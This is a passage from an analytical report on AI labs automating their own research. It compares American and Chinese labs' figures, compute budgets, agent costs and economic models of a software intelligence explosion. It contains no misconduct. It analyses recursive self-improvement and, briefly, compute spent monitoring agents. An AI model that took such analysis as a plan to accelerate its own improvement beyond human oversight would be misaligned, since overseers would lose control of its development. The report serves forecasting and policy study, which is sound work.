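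MiniMax's 30% gain and the ASI-Evolve results are about products in this sense. The PostTrainBench scores come closer to the comparison that Chen and colleagues want, because two successive GLM models were given the same task. However, Z.ai describes its test settings only for the newer model. Anthropic's test of how much each Claude model can speed up a training program has a similar design. Both tests indicate that newer models are better at research tasks, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from AI's help in building them.

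The table sets the figures from the two leading American companies beside those in MiniMax's report and on Z.ai's model page.

| What the figure measures | Anthropic and OpenAI | MiniMax and Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 | M2.7 handled 30–50% of a reinforcement-learning workflow at MiniMax |
| Share of code that AI writes | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | No figure |
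| Research tasks that agents finish unaided | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI in October 2026 | No figure |
| Agents' working time | 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday at OpenAI in August 2026 | No figure |
| Successive models on the same research task | Training program 3 times faster with Opus 4, 52 times with Mythos Preview | PostTrainBench score of 31.7 with GLM-5.2, 39.8 with GLM-5.3 |
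| Pace of model improvement | About 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | No figure |

The MiniMax and Anthropic figures in the first row count different things, so MiniMax's higher figure doesn't by itself show that it is ahead. MiniMax's is a share of one team's workflow, in which people still made the critical decisions. Anthropic's covers research and development across the company, but includes only work that Claude led. It would be above 90% if it also included work Claude did under close direction.

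A smaller project comes closer to OpenAI's breakdown by type of task. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and search, whose name seems to refer to Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district. The model's developers rated how autonomously AI worked on eleven research and engineering tasks, from L1 to L5. They rated running experiments and deployment engineering L4, meaning that AI works independently towards goals people set, but designing architectures and learning algorithms only L2. OpenAI's agents similarly do best at monitoring training runs. The ratings are the developers' opinions about autonomy, and don't measure how much time AI saved them.

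The ZGCM-1 ratings seem to conflict with the results of ASI-Evolve, which succeeded in exactly the areas rated L2. This is probably because Xu and colleagues gave their system a baseline to beat and a score to maximise, while researchers designing a new model from scratch first have to decide what is worth trying.

Chinese companies may be keeping measurements of their automation private, as American companies did until recently, so the missing figures don't show that they have automated less. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that American companies still appear to be several months ahead in AI overall and have more compute for running models. He considers Chinese researchers very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but says the shortage still hurts them. The published evidence can't establish whether Chinese companies trail by the same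 margin in automating research as they do in their models.

### Whether China is in this race at all

Some China specialists doubt that China is competing for self-improving AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, made the case at length in testimony to a US House committee in April.

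In his account, Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. The 2017 national AI plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services. The latest Five-Year Plan makes robots and other physical uses of AI a major priority, and they are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

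He sees a similar pattern in industry. Chinese companies work on efficiency because they lack chips and capital, and they win users abroad by giving away models that anyone can download and adapt. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI.

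Kyle Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, and other companies have since gone further. Z.ai announced its self-training plan five months after his testimony. MiniMax expects AI to take over data preparation, training and evaluation without human involvement. The five-stage paper, which has co-authors at ByteDance, says that automating research could give a developer a competitive advantage. Chow reports that Xiaomi's Luo Fuli said in her March speech at the Zhongguancun Forum that her field could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution.

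These statements deserve some skepticism, because Luo was speaking to potential backers, Z.ai was raising money, and "self-evolution" is loose enough to include a model that rewrites its own instructions. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai are doing real engineering, of the same kind that American companies describe as steps towards recursive self-improvement.

Competition over efficiency is also hard to separate from competition over automated research. Kyle Chan's examples of efficiency work include more efficient attention designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and ASI-Evolve automates the search for such designs. A more efficient model also lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, so a company that puts efficiency first improves its position in automated research, whatever its reasons.

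His thesis fits the state better than it fits companies. The programmes he cites direct AI towards factories, hospitals and public services, and none of the company statements shows that Beijing has made self-improving AI a national goal. The government does have ties to this research, however. Tsinghua is a state university, the Shanghai laboratory has government backing, and the forum where Luo spoke is China's leading state-backed technology event. A government decision to move scarce chips from other users to automated research would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy.

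Kyle Chan attributes China's direction to a shortage of compute and capital and to the state's priorities, and these two reasons have different implications for export controls. If the shortage is holding companies back, more chips would probably bring more work on self-improving AI. If Beijing's priorities matter more, many of the extra chips would go to serving customers and industry. MiniMax and Z.ai have announced plans for self-improving models even though they are among the smaller developers, which Chan considers especially short of compute. For companies like these, at least, the shortage looks like the more important constraint.

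## What automated research uses compute for

A chip shortage affects some parts of a company's research more than others, because the company can move chips between AI agents, experiments and training runs within days. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models.

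Two imaginary labs illustrate the trade-offs. The large one has 1 million H100e, less than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The small one has 100,000. Each uses 10% of its chips for agents, 40% for experiments, 10% for final training runs and 40% for customers. The split is based on *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. He puts research at 50%, development of the model itself at 10% and customers at 40%. He doesn't say where agents belong, so this section counts them as part of research.

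### From an idea to a new model

Suppose an agent proposes a form of attention that uses less compute. Attention is the part of a language model that the ASI-Evolve project tried to improve. The agent reads earlier work and writes the code, and other agents check it for bugs and write tests. All of this work uses inference compute. If both labs use the same model, the small lab can run a tenth as many agents.

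The large lab can also pay to run its agents faster. OpenAI sells a mode of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If the higher price reflects greater chip use, a lab that speeds up an urgent project this way has to stop some of its other agents, and the small lab has fewer to stop. Labs also need chips to supervise their agents. OpenAI says that monitoring can use about 20% as much inference compute as the work it checks, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site irtafax.com.

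The next use of compute is running experiments. The first ones use tiny models, and most ideas fail at this stage. ASI-Evolve's developers trained only five of its 1,350 attention designs at a larger size. If an idea works in tiny models, a lab still needs to test it at several sizes before trusting it.

Testing at large scale uses up chips quickly. The large lab's final training run occupies 100,000 H100e for three months, or 9 million chip-days, so a test at 1% of that scale takes 90,000 chip-days. With 400,000 H100e for experiments, the large lab can run 400 such tests in three months, while the small lab can run 40. At 10% of full scale, the large lab can run 40 tests and the small lab 4.

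The small lab can get back to 400 tests by planning a final run a tenth as large, since a 1% test then uses a tenth as much compute. If it keeps the larger final run, it has to test at smaller scales and extrapolate further. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may learn little about what works in the largest models from experiments that use little compute, although they already extrapolate from very small ones and could get better at it. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, writes that a shortage of compute leaves researchers at Chinese labs less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for those labs to recruit from the United States.

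If the new attention design proves better, the lab combines it with other improvements in a full training run. The small lab has only 10,000 H100e for final runs, so it would need two and a half years to repeat the large lab's three-month run. Using every chip it has would cut that to three months but leave none for its agents, experiments and customers, so it will more likely train a smaller model.

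Chinese labs would probably find it harder to match US labs' experiments than their pre-training runs. Analysts often measure compute by electrical power, and OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with roughly 900 H100e per megawatt. Patel estimates that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while Anthropic had multiple gigawatts. He puts the leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, at 100 to 200 megawatts in total. The best-equipped of them might just manage such a run if they used all their compute on it for two months, or for longer if their chips were less efficient. They would not have nearly enough compute for the experiments that preceded it.

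Another way to save chips is to skip pre-training and improve an existing model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. Reusing a base model also avoids waiting months for a new one, which could otherwise limit how fast automated research moves.

Finally, the new model replaces the old one as the lab's automated researcher. By a common rule of thumb, a lab with a tenth of a larger lab's training compute builds a model about a third the size, which needs about a third as many calculations per token. The smaller lab could therefore run about 30% as many agents as the larger one, rather than 10%, but each would be less capable.

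### How companies divide their compute

No leading company publishes a full breakdown of its compute use, and the available estimates use different categories. Epoch AI found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, R&D had the larger share.

Final training runs account for a small part of compute spending on research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies whose stock market filings disclosed their compute spending. They estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. Final runs probably account for a higher share of the calculations performed, because experiments leave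 chips idle more often than a big training run does.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its video models, and three companies are too few to show whether the idea is right.

The differences in total spending are much larger. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute, compared with $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax. Excluding the final runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and about 41 times as much as MiniMax. Our small lab, with a tenth of its rival's chips, is therefore less far behind its rival than either company was behind OpenAI.

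Since then, compute has moved towards post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to 7%. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pre-training.

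The two companies aren't necessarily doing less pre-training than before, even if it takes a smaller share of their compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, so 7% of the later total is more than 67% of the earlier one.

SemiAnalysis's 55% for post-training is far above Patel's 10% for developing the model itself, but post-training and pre-training together come to 62%, close to his 60% for research and development combined. SemiAnalysis most likely counts experiments on post-training as post-training, so the 55% would mostly reflect what the companies are researching.

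Post-training also involves running the model, because in reinforcement learning the model generates text each time it attempts a problem, just as it would for a customer. A lab that does a lot of reinforcement learning needs chips that are good at running models, with plenty of fast memory.

### What AI labour costs

OpenAI has the best public record of what agents cost. In late March 2026, its median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day, according to Tunguz (2026), who took the number from the company's chart. That figure had passed $600 by mid-August, then rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, a year of 250 working days would cost about $600,000 per researcher. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $11,000 a day in September and $23,000 in October, TechRadar reports.

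These are the list prices an outside customer would pay, so the cost to OpenAI is lower. Some of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models, since Astra came out in September. But the agents' running time also rose, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

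A lab that could afford $240 a day for its median researcher, a tenth of October's level, would match what OpenAI's median researcher had at some point between late March and mid-August. By this measure, a tenfold difference in AI labour was only a few months of growth at the 2026 pace.

### How many AI workers the chips can run

In October 2025 Epoch AI published a detailed count, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* The same method works for the 100,000 H100e that the large lab reserves for agents:

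1. Chips running a model reach only about 5% to 30% of their rated speed. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per H100e per day, so 100,000 perform 2 × 10²⁴.
2. A model performs about two operations per token for each of its active parameters, the ones it uses for that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 billion to 300 billion of them. With 150 billion, each token takes 300 billion operations.
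3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 6.7 trillion tokens a day.
4. If a researcher's working day equals 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, the chips can do the work of about 13 million researchers.

The last step, converting tokens into working days, is the least certain. Epoch AI tried two methods. One uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The other uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day of human work. At 8 million tokens a day, the same chips can do the work of only about 800,000 researchers.

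Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the 480,000 H100e it then used for running models, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million for one developer falls within that range, as does their more cautious conclusion that such a developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But their estimate uses Epoch AI's method, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Milkweed separately calculated in *Compute as People* that, on tasks that models can already solve, an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour.

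Another check, based on OpenAI's bills, gives a far lower number. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 agent-days gives about $420 for an eight-hour shift. At $2 per H100-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu use, $420 would rent nearly nine H100s for 24 hours. OpenAI's list prices probably include a large margin. If they are four times its costs, a shift takes a little over two H100s for 24 hours.

| Basis of the estimate | Working days of AI labour per day from 100,000 H100e |
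|---|---|
| Worked example, 500,000 tokens per working day | 13 million |
| Worked example, 8 million tokens per working day | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 1.5 million |
| Milkweed | 600,000 |
| OpenAI's October bills | 11,000 to 46,000 agent shifts |

The bottom row is rough because it divides a median bill by a running time that may be an average. An agent may also do more than a day's human work in eight hours. Still, the difference is too large to ignore. Researchers give their agents long tasks and use the strongest models available, while the token figure that Chan and colleagues use comes from benchmark runs by earlier models. Agents also work with long documents and a lot of code, and Epoch AI notes that with long texts, memory usually limits a chip more than its arithmetic speed does. "Millions of researchers" therefore looks optimistic with today's best models.

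It may not stay optimistic for long. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Better software would have to account for most of a fall that size, so a lab could run many more agents of the same quality on the same chips a year later. But companies have tended to move their researchers to stronger models instead.

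On the low estimate, the small lab's 10,000 H100e for agents would support 1,100 to 4,600 shifts a day, enough to give 200 to 800 researchers as much agent time each as OpenAI's researchers had in October. Chinese labs have small staffs, and Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A lab like this could support October's level of agent use for all its researchers, and would run short of chips for experiments before it ran short of chips for agents.

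### Customers on the same chips

Customers compete with researchers for chips, but their spending also pays for the chips. Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt. Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt used to serve customers. At that rate, the revenue from one megawatt covers its own cost and the cost of another two to four.

A company that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, and takes in $50 million for each megawatt used that way, has revenue of $20 million for every megawatt it has. That more than covers the cost of all its compute, though it still has to pay salaries and other costs. At $30 million to $40 million, which Patel uses as the current level, it roughly breaks even on compute. A year earlier, the leading companies relied on investors to cover their losses.

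Anthropic and OpenAI have rapidly increased their spending on compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure.

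Patel expects the leading companies to use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers. If revenue rose to $60 million or $70 million per megawatt, serving customers with about a fifth of a company's compute could pay for all of it. He thinks the companies would rather use the rest for research than pay out profits, though investors may object. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), calculated that if each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a company with 20 gigawatts would give up $200 billion a year by moving two gigawatts from customers to training.

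Patel believes compute has already begun to shift from serving customers to research. He argues that Anthropic keeps adding compute but its revenue no longer grows as fast as it did early in 2026, so more of the new compute must be going to research. This evidence is thin, since revenue growth could also have slowed because Anthropic was holding back its best models, a possibility Patel mentions himself, or because competitors cut their prices. At OpenAI, the share of compute used to serve customers rose between 2024 and 2025.

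Automated research can ease the conflict by making models cheaper to serve. GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%, according to a company update quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The same saving on the 400,000 H100e that serve the large lab's customers would free 80,000 of them, almost as many as the small lab has in total.

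Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese labs lack not only chips but also the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but the spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai support its claim about money.

Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Patel says that almost anyone can rent a rack of chips, download Moonshot AI's Kimi model and sell access to it at a profit. Moonshot needs no chips of its own to serve those customers, so it can keep more of its chips for research. But other companies collect revenue that could have paid for Moonshot's next chips.

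## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A lab with too little compute to run many experiments might have its agents choose them more carefully, or learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree widely about what it would take to double the pace of AI progress because they disagree about how much progress extra research labour produces when compute doesn't grow with it.

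The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a model around σ and tried to estimate it from AI companies' spending.

### A model of software progress

In their model, a developer's software improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

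A is the quality of the software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into research effort. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If λ is below 1, progress less than doubles, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes whether ideas get harder to find. Each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last if φ is below 1, and less if φ is above 1.

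The function F has a standard form in economics:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort. Adding labour alone has very different effects depending on σ, as this example with equal weights and a fixed stock of research compute shows:

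| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 0.83 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 10 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 32 times | No limit | No limit |

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Research labour becomes

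L = H + A · M / c

where H is the number of human researchers, M is the compute for running models, and c is the compute that one automated researcher needs. If staff and chips stay fixed, L eventually grows in proportion to A. An explosion then means that the growth rate of A keeps rising as A rises, and the condition for this depends on σ.

- **σ below 1.** The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F levels off at a ceiling that depends on K. That leaves dA/dt proportional to A^φ. The growth rate is proportional to A^(φ−1), which rises only if φ > 1.
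- **σ equal to 1.** F grows in proportion to A^(1−γ), so dA/dt grows in proportion to A^(φ+(1−γ)λ). An explosion requires φ + (1−γ)λ > 1.
- **σ above 1.** The labour term swamps the compute term and F grows in proportion to A. An explosion requires φ + λ > 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause a software explosion. So in their model, limited compute very probably prevents such an explosion if σ is below 1.

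This conclusion assumes that more efficient software reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for experiments. It could reduce both. If doubling A also halved the compute needed for every experiment, the lab would in effect have twice the research compute and twice the labour. Effort would double whatever σ was, and the condition would be φ + λ > 1 in all three cases. However, a lab that trains more efficiently also builds more capable models, and it may need correspondingly bigger experiments to find out what improves them, which would cancel the saving.

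### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do, so when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, they buy more of it per employee. If a 1% change in relative prices goes with a change of more than 1% in compute per employee, σ is above 1.

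The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy to swap for each other.

They then tried a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. They calculated this number as x · K / T, where T is the compute used for training models and x reflects how far researchers can scale an experiment down. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

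The answers differ so much because the price of a calculation fell while frontier training runs grew. If calculations get 30% cheaper in a year and the largest run needs four times as many, a near-frontier experiment costs 2.8 times as much as before. Over the decade, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. If the other input is taken to be compute, companies were buying much more of something that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could replace researchers. If it is taken to be near-frontier experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if they couldn't manage without those experiments.

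The data can't show which version is right, because no company publishes its research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make the ratio of research to training compute about nine to one. An error by the same factor every year would not affect σ, since the method relies on changes over time. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

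The second estimate is especially vulnerable to the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through x, so the assumption fixes the quantity whose effect the estimate is supposed to capture. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the second version's close fit, which explains 98% of the variation in the data, is to be expected.

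The other figures are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The results mostly held when Whitfill and Wu dropped some years or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but the change moves the estimate from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

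Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors.

### How high the ceiling might be

Even if σ is below 1, automated research could speed up progress a lot before reaching the ceiling. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, in line with the 32 in the table above. At that rate, two and a half years of progress would take a month, which most people would call an explosion whatever the mathematical definition. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

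The ceiling is very sensitive to compute's weight, which nobody has measured well. If σ stays at 0.83, increasing the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 6, while reducing the weight to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 400.

*Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a talent pool 1,000 times as large, in which every AI worker is as productive as the best human researchers. It estimates that progress would speed up by a factor of only 25, because the workers would have to wait for compute to test their ideas. The group therefore argues that even if China had two to four times as much research talent as the United States, this would matter very little compared with the American advantage in compute.

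That seems to understate how much talent matters. If each doubling of talent speeds up progress by the same proportion, the 25-fold estimate implies that four times the talent would nearly double the pace of progress.

The same assumption puts the estimates from Anthropic and Redwood Research on a common scale and makes them comparable with company budgets. If a company divides its money efficiently, labour's share of research spending equals the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models.

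| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up from 1,000 times the research labour |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 40 times faster work doubles progress | 3.7 times |
| Labour is a third of research cost | 10 times |
| Redwood Research: 5 times faster work doubles progress | 20 times |
| AI Futures Project | 25 times |

These are rough extrapolations that don't all measure progress in the same way. If σ is below 1, the first three are too high, because each doubling of labour adds less than the one before. Still, they suggest that people who disagree sharply about today's productivity gains agree that a thousandfold increase in labour would increase progress by far less than a thousandfold.

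The discussion so far treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, which may understate what AI could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and models greater efficiency, which supplies more AI labour from the same chips, separately from greater capability, which lets AI do research tasks it couldn't do before.

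For a lab short of compute, the quality of its AI researchers matters more than their number. A million copies of a mediocre researcher will mostly propose experiments that aren't worth running. A better researcher might find the right experiment on the third attempt instead of the thirtieth, which for that problem is equivalent to having ten times the chips. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that current models are weakest at judging which experiments to run.

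### Whether progress would feed on itself

If compute doesn't hold research back, the effect of the extra researchers depends on whether they find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure this. In the model's notation, r = λ/(1−φ), so r > 1 is the same condition as φ + λ > 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. Two extend well below 1, running from about 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7, and the third runs from 1.1 to 3.2.

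Chan and colleagues calculated what such values would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and 1−φ is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

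The timetable depends on more than r. With λ at 0.7 and 1−φ at 0.5, r is still 1.4, but the same acceleration takes about two and a half years. The lower values may be more realistic, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Whitfill and Wu rule out in their model.

The calculation also leaves out compute. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires labour's weight in research, 1−γ, to be greater than 1/r, which is about 83% if r is 1.2 and 53% if r is 1.9. If researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost, labour's weight is too low for an explosion even in this middle case.

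Chan and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of r might be wrong. The data come from years when compute grew quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. This means r could be lower than history suggests if the stock of chips is fixed. It could also be higher, since most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools around the model.

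Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were paying for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. Such methods would help any developer short of chips, but nobody has shown how much progress they could bring.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by roughly 6.5 points. They assume that r is 1, so for the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn increase research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In spring 2026, Anthropic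 staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point over those 16 points. The gain would have had to be around tenfold to reach 15% per point.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that r is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's values, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13% per point, so 9% could be just enough or clearly too little, even if staff did not overestimate their gain. The effect per point seems to be growing as models improve. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October is not clear evidence of a larger effect per point, because their newer model had probably gained more points as well.

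### Limits on working in parallel and on speed

Running a million researchers at once creates problems that more chips may not solve. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues against the standard models' assumption that a large enough research force can make progress arbitrarily fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. The researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and combine what they find.

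AI researchers that are copies of the same model can share code and logs immediately and don't need years of training, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Whether and when automated research produces an explosion depends on how quickly the methods for coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion stands. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually, but thinks historical estimates of r alone can't establish this. Where coordination limits research,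 extra chips for running agents also lose much of their value.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what he calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor that takes over the research. Standard models treat improvement as continuous and predict infinite growth by a certain date if r is above 1. But each round of improvement takes time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a limited number fit into a year, and growth can't become infinite by any date, however large the gain from each round.

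Ord illustrates the exception with a model from 1985. In the model, computers double in speed after two years, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years. This requires the time between generations to keep shrinking towards zero. Ord thinks it will instead reach a minimum, because training a model takes months and building a better chip factory takes years. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replaced people in the research process, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

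This weakens any forecast based on r alone. Ord shows that r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation times change later. He doesn't find this reassuring about safety, because research that ran ten times faster, even with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### When the stock of chips can grow

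Treating the stock of chips as fixed is a reasonable simplification over months, but over several years companies buy more chips and AI helps to design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and a larger economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

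In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite. Tasks that AI can't yet do slow this down but don't prevent it, as long as automation spreads fast enough. The simulation is too simple for the six years to be taken as a forecast. But it does show that even if limited compute stops a software explosion, a broader one may still come later for anyone able to get the additional hardware.

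### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate over whether more researchers can make up for scarce compute relies on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

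A survey like that probably couldn't tell a low σ from a high one. In the example with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers can judge their team's output precisely enough to notice the difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would make the difference easy to see, because effort would double if σ is 0.5 and grow about 30-fold if σ is 2. A company can run that experiment with AI agents, although it couldn't hire enough people to do it.

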